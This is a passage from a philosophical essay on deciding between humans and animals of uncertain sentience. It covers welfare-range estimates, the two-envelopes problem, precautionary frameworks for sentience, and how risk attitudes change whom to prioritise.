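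The researchers treated a trait as absent when they found no evidence either way, which lowers the figures for little-studied animals. They suspect this largely explains why fish score below pigs and chickens. They also find it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but they kept the result because they worried about bias towards vertebrates and saw no principled way to correct it.

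A welfare range compares how intense feelings can be at a given time, so a range of about a third does not mean that three chickens are worth one human life. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an animal has half a human's range and lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80, so the human's capacity for welfare over a whole life is 2 × 8 = 16 times as great. To value an improvement in an animal's life, we also need to know how far it moves the animal within its range. If a chicken's range were a tenth of a human's, and moving it out of a cage removed a quarter of the worst suffering it could have, a year of the better conditions would be worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of a healthy human year.

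The latest version of the project is a 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says that the basic method has not changed, although some of the numbers differ from those of 2023. He still thinks the main result is right, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain. On his own page for the book, he calls the results tentative and "proof-of-concept".

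The estimates also affect the ranking in Shriver's fire. If we use Duffy's average credences and still ignore differences in what the animals have to lose, the fish come first with about 22.6, but the ants rise from last place to a close second with 21. Once we include welfare ranges, we can compare only the chickens and the fish, because the project published no ranges for cows or ants. Duffy's median ranges put the fifteen chickens first, with 4.9 against 4.4 for fifty carp. Her average ranges put the carp first, with 8.8 against 4.9, because some of the models and simulations give carp a very large range, which raises the average. Expected value uses averages, so on this principle the team should save the carp. Someone who read only the medians, the figures in Rethink Priorities' main table, would save the chickens.

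### Which input does the work

Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, argues that the disagreement over whether to put simpler animals first is mostly about welfare ranges, so evidence that these animals are sentient does not settle it. He says that people who would put them first usually cite this evidence and the animals' huge numbers. But someone could be certain that shrimp and insects feel pain and still think they feel it too faintly to deserve priority, a view Buhler does not defend.

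The estimates support his view. The 5th and 95th percentiles for the probability that crabs are sentient differ by a factor of about 11. A commenter on Buhler's post assumes that all animals are sentient and varies only the welfare range, making it proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0 and 2. In Duffy's table, shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans. A power of 0 gives a shrimp the same welfare range as a human, a power of 1 gives it about a millionth of that range, and a power of 2 about a trillionth. The commenter therefore estimates that a campaign for more humane shrimp slaughter does from 1.68 millionths to 1.68 million times as much good per dollar as the best charities that help humans.

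This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from numbers and credences alone, but not for the expected value principle, which also accounts for the welfare range. A defender of small animals can reply that a tiny brain is better evidence that an animal feels nothing than that it feels very little. If pain exists to seize an animal's attention, a shrimp that feels pain at all may feel pain that takes up all of its attention. That is a reason to doubt that a shrimp's welfare range must be tiny, though it falls well short of showing that the range is close to a human's.

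Better measurements may not show which of two animals is suffering more, either. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* argues that the data fit more than one conclusion. If two animals respond differently to the same injury, one may be suffering more, or both may be suffering equally, with one responding more strongly.

### Inventing credences

Shriver thinks that some version of the probabilistic approach, alongside precautionary rules, should guide most decisions of this kind, but he has doubts about how people use it. Nobody knows the true probability that ants are sentient, so the numbers are personal estimates. If a study found that termites have nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to injury, our credence in their sentience should rise, but Shriver says we could give only the vaguest idea of how much.

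A rescue crew that guesses at a 30% chance of finding a person in a collapsed house can dig and see, and after enough houses it will know how often tapping means a survivor. But nobody has ever found out for certain whether a termite feels, so nobody can check whether credences of 10% in such cases are too high or too low. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* similarly objects that the researchers' own beliefs affected the published estimates through the choice of models and traits, the weight of each, and the probabilities of sentience.

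Shriver replies that credences about sentience don't always need to be precise. In a choice between one cow and 10,000 chickens, no reasonable difference in credence could outweigh the difference in numbers. This reply helps when one group is far larger, but not when the groups are closer in size or the credence could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

His other doubt is that the approach gives weight to too many things. Theories of consciousness often exclude one another, so a credence that draws on all of them will partly reflect evidence that is irrelevant under the true theory. If a rescuer is 60% confident in a theory on which fish feel and 40% confident in one on which they don't, neither theory supports the resulting credence of 0.6 that fish feel.

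I think this is less worrying than it sounds.

 

Weighing several theories of sentience can produce a probability that none of them supports, just as a forecaster who is unsure which of two weather models is right gives a probability of rain that neither model supports. This is sensible until one of the theories fails. The danger is that people include a theory without asking whether it is any good. Shriver notes that it is easy to hear that an expert thinks fish feel nothing, lower one's credence a little, and never examine the expert's reasons. One common test for pain, for example, is whether an opioid painkiller changes how an animal responds to injury. Because there are opioid receptors outside the brain, the drug can dampen a reflex without affecting anything the animal feels, so anyone who raised their credence because of such a result should lower it again. This is why Shriver wants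 scientists to keep looking for the correct theory, even though decisions cannot wait for it.

### The two-envelopes problem

Even a rescuer with reasonable credences can get contradictory answers from the formula, depending on the unit used to measure moral weight. Suppose a rescuer is certain that chickens feel but thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1/100 of a human or for as much as a human. If the rescuer sets a human's weight at 1, a chicken's expected weight is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. But the rescuer could equally well set a chicken's weight at 1. A human's weight is then either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, so a chicken is worth 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02 of a human.

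| Unit of measurement | Human's expected weight | Chicken's expected weight | Chicken as a fraction of a human | One human or ten chickens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 | 0.505 | 0.505 | Chickens (5.05 against 1) |
| One chicken | 50.5 | 1 | About 0.02 | Human (50.5 against 10) |

The rescuer's beliefs are the same in both rows, but the choice of unit determines who lives whenever there are between 2 and 50 chickens. The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Similar reasoning there seems to show that you should always swap the envelope you hold for the other one.

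The contradiction arises because each calculation holds a different species' moral weight constant. Measuring in humans assumes that a human matters equally on both hypotheses and that only the chicken's weight is in doubt. Measuring in chickens fixes the chicken's weight instead, so far more is at stake if humans matter 100 times as much, and that hypothesis dominates the average.

Doubt about sentience alone is easier to handle. We know that humans feel, and a human's loss is just as great whether or not beetles feel, so it makes sense to hold the human's weight constant. If we used a beetle's weight as the unit instead, a human would be worth infinitely many beetles on the hypothesis that beetles feel nothing. Shriver's original calculation is safe for a similar reason, since it counts sentient lives and treats them all as equal.

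The choice of unit matters more for the published welfare ranges, because they average over models that give animals different weights, and they measure everything relative to humans. The neuron-count model gives a chicken about 0.0024 of a human's range, so a human's range is about 410 times a chicken's. If ranges were measured relative to chickens instead, and this model made up one ninth of the average, it alone would add 410 ÷ 9, or about 46, to the human's expected range. A chicken would then have at most about 0.022 of a human's range, compared with the published figure of roughly a third.

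One solution is to hold the value of human experience constant, because it is the only kind we know firsthand. A person knows how bad a burn feels, and learning that chickens feel burns much less would not make that person's burn any worse. On this view, 0.505 is the right answer, and it is a mistake to use chicken experience as the fixed unit.

This works less well when the doubt is about ethics. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) argues that if advice about climate change should allow for uncertainty about temperatures, it should also allow for uncertainty about how much future generations matter. By the same reasoning, a rescuer should allow for the possibility that Kagan is right about hierarchy. But hierarchy could mean that a chicken's pain matters less than unitarians think or that a human's matters more, and we can't tell which from knowing how a burn feels. Tarsney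 (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that how we compare rival theories should depend on their content, including their explanations of why things have value. If a hierarchical theory starts from the full value of a person's pain and discounts it for other animals, that is a reason to hold the human's weight constant. If the theory doesn't specify a starting point, we still don't know which weight to hold constant.

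Another option is to give each hypothesis the same total weight to divide among everyone in danger. With one human and one chicken, the chicken then counts about 0.34 as much as the human. With one human and ten chickens, each chicken counts exactly 0.1 as much, so the rescuer should be indifferent between saving the human and saving all ten chickens. This method implies that each chicken matters less when more chickens are in danger, which is hard to believe.

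Holding human experience constant is the most convincing solution when the doubt is about what chickens feel, but this approach has the odd consequence that two beings who agree on the probabilities can make opposite choices. A human and an alien might each know only their own species' pain from the inside, and agree that an alien is equally likely to feel as much as a human or 1/100 as much. If a fire threatens one human and ten aliens, the human, holding human experience constant, would save the aliens, while the alien, holding alien experience constant, would save the human.

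## Precaution: acting as if a being is sentient

Under a precautionary principle, credible but incomplete evidence of sentience can justify protecting a being. For example, a government deciding whether restaurants may boil lobsters alive can set a standard of evidence for sentience and protect every animal that meets it. It does not need to estimate the probability that lobsters are sentient or decide how many lobsters are worth one human.

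The idea comes from environmental policy. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain.

### One indicator in one species

The philosopher Jonathan Birch adapted the principle to animals in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). People often urged lawmakers to give animals the benefit of the doubt, but it was unclear how much evidence this required or what lawmakers should then do. Birch proposed a rule about evidence, BAR, and a rule about decisions, ACT. Under BAR, the evidence is sufficient for a whole order of animals once experiments that meet normal scientific standards have found "at least one credible indicator of sentience" in at least one of its species. Under ACT, animal protection law should aim to cover every animal for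 which the evidence is sufficient.

The biologist Robert Elwood found evidence that decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish, weigh avoiding harmful stimuli against other things they want. Birch counts this as a credible indicator of sentience, and under his rules it is enough to bring the whole order under the law. Shriver presumes that this would at least rule out boiling lobsters alive. He contrasts Birch's approach with laws that protect only the animals that are sentient according to the best current theory. If lawmakers protect only vertebrates and the theory behind that choice is wrong, a vast amount of suffering may result. Birch's rules let them protect lobsters while scientists still disagree about theories.

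Commentators disagreed about whether the standard of evidence was too low or too high. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, thought it so low that general problems with drawing conclusions from limited evidence could overwhelm the case for acting. Rachael Brown (2017) thought it too demanding in some situations. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, changed both rules in reply. Under the revised rules, lawmakers could extend protection from an order with credible indicators to its evolutionary relatives, and a single indicator might sometimes warrant urgent research instead of immediate protection.

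The approach has already affected legislation. In 2021 Birch led a group that reviewed the evidence on decapods and on cephalopods, such as octopuses, and the British government followed the group's advice to include both in animal welfare law. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) offers a new argument for using a threshold and proposes revisions meant to let fewer animals that feel nothing pass it.

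### Sentience candidates

Birch's later book, *The edge of sentience* (2024), extends the framework to unresponsive patients, human fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. He now asks policymakers to decide whether something is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient.

A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for them to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions. Under the second condition, an animal can fail to qualify because nobody has studied it enough. Birch counts all adult vertebrates and all adult insects as candidates, but insect larvae, spiders and snails only as investigation priorities. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel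 and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that some of the investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates.

Birch builds on a duty that he thinks every reasonable ethical view accepts, which is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. If a decision might make a sentience candidate suffer, it is negligent to take it without considering which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. He would give that question to citizens' panels, randomly selected groups that hear from experts and advise policymakers. The panels would put each proposal through four tests, which a proposal to stun lobsters before slaughter might pass as follows:

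- **Permissible in principle:** stunning a lobster breaks no legal or ethical rule.
- **Adequate:** it reduces the risk of a painful death to an acceptable level.
- **Reasonably necessary:** it does no more than the risk requires, whereas closing every seafood restaurant would.
- **Consistent:** it fits the way the law already treats the slaughter of pigs and cattle.

Birch recommends continuing to farm lobsters but stunning them before killing them. He would ban octopus farming, because he thinks such complex and intelligent animals would be very hard to farm humanely.

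Under the 2017 rules, lawmakers would go directly from evidence of sentience to legal protection. Under the later framework, a panel first considers any being that qualifies as a sentience candidate, and it may recommend extensive protection or very little.

### One chance in a thousand

Birch does not say how probable sentience has to be. Sebo's *The Moral Circle* argues that a being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering should get at least some moral consideration. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long had used the same figure in a 2023 paper on AI systems. Sebo (2024) compares the two books in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* and says that Birch seems to have a higher threshold in mind, although some of the difference may be terminological. When Sebo says that a being merits consideration, he sometimes means only that people should study it further.

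Sebo's threshold of one in a thousand is very low. Silkworms had the lowest probability of sentience in Duffy's table of farmed species, and even the bottom of their range, 0.002, is twice that threshold.

Regan would give borderline animals the benefit of the doubt and treat them as subjects-of-a-life, though he set no numerical threshold. They would then have the same inherent value as humans but, like the dog in his lifeboat case, could still be the first thrown overboard.

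One of Sebo's chapter titles is "If you might matter, we should assume you do". Suppose that two creatures each have a 0.001 chance of being sentient and, if sentient, have as much to lose as a human. A rescuer who took the title literally would save them and let a human drown, although the expected number of sentient lives saved is only 0.002. This is the tie-breaker from the flood case with a very low probability threshold. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means the title literally, and note that he is neutral between assuming sentience and multiplying by its probability.

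Any threshold also has to rule out absurd cases without ruling out real ones. Danaher (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, discusses the worry that we would have to take seriously a minute chance that rocks are conscious and feel pain when we stand on them. The usual response is to ignore tiny risks, but people disagree about which risks are tiny. The philosopher Nicholas Agar lets each person's own credence decide. Danaher suggests weighing the stakes on both sides, since the benefits of carrying on as normal may outweigh a very small risk to rocks. This is a better answer, but it makes the threshold little more than a way to save time, because once we have compared the risk with what we would give up to avoid it, we do not also need to ask whether the risk exceeds a threshold.

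### Why a bar cannot settle a rescue

If a threshold for treating animals as sentient is also used to set priorities, one extra chicken can outweigh far stronger evidence that cows are sentient, as in Shriver's choice between saving 99 cows and 100 chickens. On the expected value principle, if the credence for cows is 0.95, saving the chickens is better only if the credence for chickens is above 0.95 × 99 ÷ 100 = 0.9405, which would be a remarkably high credence to base on one criterion out of ten.

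Shriver does not think this refutes Birch, whose rules were meant to help lawmakers decide which animals to protect, not to settle such choices. The chickens come first only if someone adds the rule that all lives above the bar count equally. Shriver proposes using precaution to decide which animals get basic protection, and also when wrongly treating an animal as insentient could do great harm and wrongly treating it as sentient would do little. Where protecting one group means giving up another, he would use the probabilistic calculation instead, though he adds that rights and autonomy may matter as well.

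This seems right, as long as the bar does not also determine which animals enter the calculation. Suppose a rescuer can save either one adult beetle or ten beetle grubs, and each animal has the same amount to lose if it feels anything. The rescuer's credence in sentience is 0.2 for the beetle and 0.1 for each grub. If only sentience candidates enter the calculation, the grubs are excluded and the beetle comes first however many grubs there are. If all the animals enter it, the grubs come first, because together they count for 1 and the beetle counts for 0.2. Cooks and inspectors need a legal list of protected animals to know what to do, but the rescuer does not, and the grubs' absence from Birch's list may only mean that few scientists have studied them.

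Precautions could also increase gradually with the evidence, so that stronger evidence of sentience justifies more demanding ones. Carranza Pinedo (2026) addresses the general question in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*.

### Which mistake is worse

The main argument for a low bar is that wrongly denying sentience is worse than wrongly granting it. Birch opens his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed she was not conscious and kept a tube in her airway for months without sedating her. He argues that people who treat sentient beings as if they felt nothing often harm them terribly. Treating an insentient being as sentient may waste time and money, but he thinks the harm is often less serious and easier to control. Shriver agrees, though he allows that industries such as fishing could call their economic losses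 serious too.

Suppose that a precaution has the same cost whether or not the animal feels, and prevents a harm only if it does. Its expected benefit is then greater than its cost when

> credence in sentience > cost of the precaution ÷ harm prevented if the animal is sentient

In this table, a human's death counts as a loss of 100 units, and each drowning creature would lose as much as a human if it is sentient. The other figures are invented.

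| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented if sentient | Worth taking if the credence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunning a lobster before cooking it | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Closing a fishery | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Saving ten creatures instead of one human | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Saving one creature instead of one human | 100 | 100 | 1, so never |

The argument works well for the lobster, because stunning is a small burden compared with the suffering it may prevent. It fails in the bottom row, where wrongly treating the creature as sentient results in a human death. The argument assumes that false alarms do little harm, but in a rescue, protecting one being means leaving another to die.

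Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object more generally that if Birch claims only that wrongly denying sentience is "often" worse than wrongly granting it, then wrongly granting it could be worse just as often. If he means that wrongly denying it tends to be worse, he has to know how frequent and how severe each kind of mistake is, which depends on the facts in dispute. Even someone sure that insects feel could not infer that harming a million of them is worse than harming one human.

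Danaher argues that with artificial beings, wrongly granting moral status may be worse than wrongly denying it. How bad the mistake is depends on the status granted. If people mistakenly gave mice a little moral status, they might only have to handle them more carefully, but giving mice nearly human status would mean ending pest control and devoting a great deal of time and money to their welfare. Danaher assumes that the question about artificial beings is whether they have this kind of high status, and he says his argument is much weaker otherwise.

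Danaher questions the usual reply that compassion grows with use, so that people who care about robots will also care more about everyone else. A parent who has a second child, he notes, may love both equally, but the first child still gets less of the parent's time unless the parent cuts back on something else. He also cites a survey of about 1,000 Americans by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked people to place others in circles of moral concern. A third of participants put animals and nature ahead of stigmatised human groups, and total concern seemed to be much the same for everyone. As Danaher acknowledges, this was one study of an unrepresentative sample. It also compared different people, so it doesn't show that anyone who came to care more about forests would care less about humans.

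Danaher also argues that nobody has to create artificial beings of doubtful status, so we could avoid wronging them by not making them. That is a good reason not to make them, but it does little to justify denying standing to any that already exist. The argument also doesn't apply to the beetle in the flood, because we don't choose whether it exists.

### Which way caution points

"Err on the side of caution" is incomplete advice until someone says which error to avoid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with a kind of fishing that may hurt fish. Someone who most wants to avoid causing pain will ban it until there is good evidence that the fish feel nothing, while someone who most wants to avoid wronging the people who catch and eat fish will allow it until there is good evidence that the fish suffer. Both are being cautious. (The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks a related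 question about Birch's book, namely which risks and whose attitudes towards them should count.)

They also worry about liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. They point out that if speculative harms were enough to justify restrictions, Catholics could demand a ban on every other form of worship by claiming that it harmed them. On their reading, Mill assumed a principle of caution that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

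Birch can answer the worry about speculative harms by pointing to his standard of evidence, which a controlled experiment on crabs could meet but a complaint about someone else's prayers could not. He can answer the larger objection by appealing to proportionality. His principle calls only for proportionate protection of fish, and a panel could not judge whether a ban was proportionate without considering what fishing communities would lose. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, a summary of his book, Birch (2025) also argues that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were overconfident that sentience was absent. If most past mistakes have gone in that direction, it makes sense to correct for them by leaning towards protection.

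Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that proportionality would block the extreme conclusions, but object that Birch leaves it to committees without explaining it. An ordinary panel would surely think it disproportionate to raze London to prevent the countless insect deaths there each year. They ask why, if the aim is to avoid harming sentient beings and animals in London outnumber people by several orders of magnitude. They expect human panels to favour human interests, and they doubt that panels of 150 to 450 people could master a technical subject or give everyone a chance to speak. Sebo reports a similar complaint from the legal scholar John Adenitire, who argues that because Birch wants reforms that people of every reasonable view can accept as fair, he risks giving a veto to anyone whose reasonable view favours the status quo.

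Requiring precautions to be proportionate answers the objection that caution has no direction, but it also makes probability relevant again. A panel cannot judge whether a precaution is proportionate without some idea of how likely the animals are to feel, how many there are, how much they might suffer and what burdens the precaution would impose. It can make these judgements roughly, through discussion, which may be wiser than multiplying invented numbers. But a panel writing instructions for Shriver's firefighters would still have to compare cows with fish, and classifying both as sentience candidates would not help it do so.

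### Attention without a fixed weight

Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, think that uncertainty about sentience matters more for what kind of people to be than for what to do. They accept that it sometimes justifies particular actions, especially when these require little sacrifice. For example, the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments, which took a few extra minutes. Similarly, someone buying a tie can choose a synthetic one over silk. The case is much weaker for replacing a lawn with gravel to reduce insect suffering, because the same money and effort could go to animals that certainly feel, or to people.

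Resources used for one precaution can't be used for another, a problem that has been called the "price of precaution". A precaution is therefore justified only if it might prevent suffering and is better than the other precautions one could take with the same resources. Protecting animals that may not be sentient also carries a risk, because if they turn out to feel nothing, the resources used to protect them were wasted.

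Knutsson and Munthe instead argue from character. If there are sound scientific reasons to think that an animal can suffer, a decent person will be disposed to notice it and consider its possible interests. There are such reasons for fish and some invertebrates, and people often affect these animals, so a decent person will often have to notice them. Knutsson and Munthe say that the possible harm of treading on insects would affect how such a person decides whether to walk in the woods, but they do not say whether she would stop.

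Several kinds of moral theory can support the argument. Some Aristotelian philosophers treat caution as a virtue between rashness and excessive caution. A consequentialist can value a cautious disposition because people with a narrow view of what matters are likely to do harm without noticing. Neither has to decide how much weight a beetle's interests have.

For someone who has to choose between victims, the argument's main weakness is that it doesn't settle whom to save. Two equally attentive rescuers facing one human and a thousand beetles could choose differently, one saving the human and the other the beetles. Knutsson and Munthe accept that their approach gives less specific guidance than a rule about actions, and they offer it as a complement to such rules. Attention matters most when helping requires almost no sacrifice. A rescuer who has never thought of beetles as possible victims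 won't notice that she could carry a beetle on her sleeve while taking a human to dry ground.

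## How attitudes to risk change the ranking

Suppose the rescuer in the flood can save either one human or ten creatures. The creatures are either all sentient or all not, and the rescuer's credence that they are sentient is 0.2. If they are sentient, each would lose as much as the human by drowning. The expected value principle favors saving the creatures by 2 to 1. Both options are risky, though a cautious rescuer might hesitate to save the creatures. Saving them carries a 0.8 chance of letting a human drown for nothing, while saving the human carries a 0.2 chance of letting ten beings drown who each had as much to lose.

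"Risk averse" can mean at least three things here. Some people most want to avoid the worst outcome, which is the death of ten sentient creatures. Others most want to avoid wasting the rescue on beings that feel nothing. Others distrust the 0.2, since nobody can check it, and would rather act on odds they know.

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a post for Rethink Priorities, works out what each attitude implies. Her main point is that people can resist putting shrimp before humans without claiming that humans matter more. (The subject later reached the journal *Ethics* in an article by Clatterbuck and Fischer (2024), *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience*.)

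### A hundred million shrimp

Clatterbuck uses invented numbers to compare two projects of similar cost. One would raise the value of each life from −0.01 to 0 for 100 million farmed shrimp. The other would raise it from 10 to 50 for 1,000 humans. The humans are certainly sentient, and the credence that shrimp are sentient is 0.1.

If shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them, their lives have a total value of 100,000,000 × −0.01 = −1,000,000. The humans' lives are worth 10,000 without help and 50,000 with it. Each total in the table is the sum of the shrimp's value and the humans' value.

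| Option | Total if shrimp are sentient (0.1) | Total if they are not (0.9) | Expected value | Value under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |

The expected value of helping the humans, for example, is 0.1 × −950,000 + 0.9 × 50,000 = −50,000. A risk-neutral person therefore helps the shrimp.

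The philosopher Lara Buchak devised the rule in the last column for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. In her working example, she squares the probability. Clatterbuck illustrates this with a coin flip that wins you $200 on heads and loses you $100 on tails. The bet's ordinary expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = $50, so it is worth taking. Under Buchak's rule, its value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so it is not worth taking.

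In the shrimp case, the worst outcome of helping the humans is −950,000, with a 0.9 chance of doing 1,000,000 better, so the rule gives −950,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000 = −140,000. Helping the shrimp leaves a total of 10,000 whether or not they feel, so its value stays the same, and its lead over helping the humans grows from 60,000 to 150,000. In terms of total value, the shrimp project is more like insurance than the gamble many people would call it, because it removes the only possibility in which things go very badly.

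Someone averse to waste judges an option by how much it adds compared with doing nothing. Helping the humans adds 40,000 for certain. Helping the shrimp has a 0.1 chance of adding 1,000,000 and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 100,000 in expectation. If we square the probability here too, helping the shrimp is worth only 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the humans come first.

Both rules square a probability, but they have opposite effects on this choice. Buchak's rule squares the 0.9 chance that shrimp feel nothing, which is like raising the credence in their sentience from 0.1 to 0.19. The rule against waste squares the 0.1 chance that they feel, which is like lowering it to 0.01. The attitudes therefore lead people to switch from the humans to the shrimp at different points:

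| Attitude | Credence above which 100 million shrimp come first | Number of shrimp above which they come first at a credence of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to the worst outcome | about 0.02 | about 21 million |
| Neutral about risk | 0.04 | 40 million |
| Averse to waste | 0.2 | 400 million |

Aversion to waste does not give humans strict priority, since enough shrimp still outweigh them. In this example, it also puts the humans first only for people much more sceptical about shrimp sentience than Rethink Priorities. Clatterbuck notes that Rethink Priorities' estimate of the probability that shrimp are sentient averages 0.426. At that figure, the shrimp project is worth 0.426² × 1,000,000, or about 181,000, even to someone averse to waste.

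### Adding chickens

Clatterbuck then adds a project that would help 1 million chickens by raising each from −1 to 1. The credence that chickens are sentient is 0.9. She assumes that shrimp are sentient only if chickens are, so there is a 0.1 chance that both are sentient, a 0.8 chance that only chickens are and a 0.1 chance that neither is.

| Project | Expected value | Buchak's rule | Expected difference | Aversion to waste |
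|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help shrimp | −890,000 | −980,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The chickens come first in every column. (Clatterbuck's post has 810,000 where the calculation gives 1,620,000, but the order is the same.) Squaring a credence of 0.9 gives 0.81, so aversion to waste reduces the chickens' lead only slightly. Each chicken gains a twentieth of what each human gains, but there are 1,000 times as many chickens. Under aversion to waste, the humans would come first only if each chicken's gain fell from 2 to less than 0.05.

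These rules therefore all give little support to the view that humans should come before animals in general. Clatterbuck admits that some readers will dislike this result nearly as much as the one about shrimp.

### Unknown odds

Clatterbuck uses another coin example to explain the dislike of unknown odds. Matt has seen the coin land heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses. Pat knows nothing about it, so for all she knows it always lands heads or never does. Both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. They can take $1 for certain or accept a bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails. The bet's expected value is $2.50 for both, but someone who dislikes unknown odds might accept it in Matt's position and refuse it in Pat's.

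Our credences about shrimp are more like Pat's than Matt's. Clatterbuck concludes that someone with this attitude should either help the humans or pay for research into which animals are sentient. A charity can pay for research, but a rescuer on a riverbank can't wait for the results. She also cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who objects to ranking projects by their estimated value without considering how reliable the estimates are. Such a ranking can favor a project because nobody has studied it enough to rule out an enormous benefit.

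Clatterbuck gives no formula for this attitude. One simple rule would be to judge each project by the least favourable credence that the evidence allows. She reports a 90% interval of 0.2 to 0.7 for Rethink Priorities' estimate of shrimp sentience. At 0.2, the expected difference from helping the shrimp is still 200,000, compared with 40,000 from helping the humans. The humans would come first only if the low end were below 0.04.

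The result is even worse for the humans if we apply the rule to total value. Helping the shrimp leaves a total of 10,000 whatever the credence, while helping the humans has an expected total of −650,000 if the credence is 0.7. By this measure, helping the humans is the project with unknown odds. Disliking unknown odds therefore supports Clatterbuck's conclusion only if we measure the difference a project makes and penalize uncertainty severely.

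Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* extends this kind of analysis to wild animals, the most abundant of which have low and vague probabilities of sentience. It concludes that doing nothing for wild animals is hard to justify whatever one's attitude to risk.

### Humans first without a hierarchy

Some people would put the humans before the shrimp because they accept a hierarchical view like Kagan's. If human welfare counts ten times as much as shrimp welfare, Clatterbuck's expected values become 100,000 for helping the shrimp and 400,000 for helping the humans. Any multiplier above 2.5 puts the humans first. She doubts that such multipliers are justified. They give identical experiences different values depending on who has them, and nothing seems to determine whether a human should count 2, 10 or 100 times as much as a shrimp.

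Aversion to waste produces the same ratio, 10,000 to 40,000, while treating equal welfare equally. In this kind of choice, squaring the credence has the same effect as dividing human welfare by the credence. A human's welfare would in effect count ten times as much as a shrimp's at a credence of 0.1, twice as much at 0.5 and no more at 1.

New evidence therefore affects choices differently under the two views. If experiments raised the credence in shrimp sentience to 0.3, the shrimp project would be worth 0.09 × 1,000,000 = 90,000 to a donor averse to waste, who would switch to the shrimp. A donor who believed in hierarchy and multiplied human welfare by 30 would still help the humans even if shrimp were certainly sentient, because 30 × 40,000 = 1,200,000 is more than 1,000,000.

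They also differ over combinations of bets. Clatterbuck imagines a donor called Shane who won't spend money on shrimp because he gives them only a 0.1 chance of being sentient. He might still divide the money among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms. If each has an independent 0.1 chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one is sentient is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

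Suppose the money is divided equally among five species, and each share would add 200,000 if the species it helps is sentient. The expected difference is still 100,000, but the value to a donor averse to waste rises from 10,000 to about 34,900. Dividing the same money among ten such species would raise it to about 49,900, more than the 40,000 from helping the humans. A hierarchy gives no such reason to spread the money. Spreading it helps only if sentience in one species is at least partly independent of sentience in the others. As Clatterbuck points out, if sentience is hard to evolve and tends to persist once it has evolved, it is more likely that all invertebrates are sentient or that none are. If their sentience were completely linked, dividing the money would leave the value at 10,000.

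Clatterbuck's complaint that the multipliers are arbitrary also applies to attitudes to risk. She acknowledges this objection but doesn't try to justify any particular rule. Squaring the credence of 0.1 is only one example. Any power above about 1.4 would put the humans first, and any lower power would put the shrimp first. A donor could therefore choose the power that gave the answer they wanted, just as a believer in hierarchy could choose the multiplier.

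Aversion to waste is even easier to test. A donor who refuses to help shrimp because the money would probably achieve nothing should also be reluctant to fund medical research with a one-in-ten chance of success. If the donor minds low odds only when the beneficiaries are shrimp, the refusal is probably due to their species.

### The desire to make a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) object in *On the desire to make a difference* that this kind of risk aversion is not purely benevolent. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever makes it so, but someone who wants to make a difference may care too much about their own part in improving it. In one of their examples, Jon hears about a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is mild, his help will save two people and one will still die. If it is severe, his help will save six and 14 will still die. Jon hopes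 it is severe so that he can save more people.

Jon's hope is unattractive but harmless, since he can't affect the size of the landslide. Aversion to waste can also lead to bad choices. Greaves and colleagues show this with a coin toss, but their example works just as well with a credence of 0.5 that some creatures are sentient:

| Option | Total value if the creatures are sentient | Total value if they are not |
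|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Help humans | 0 | 10 |
| Help creatures | 20 | 0 |

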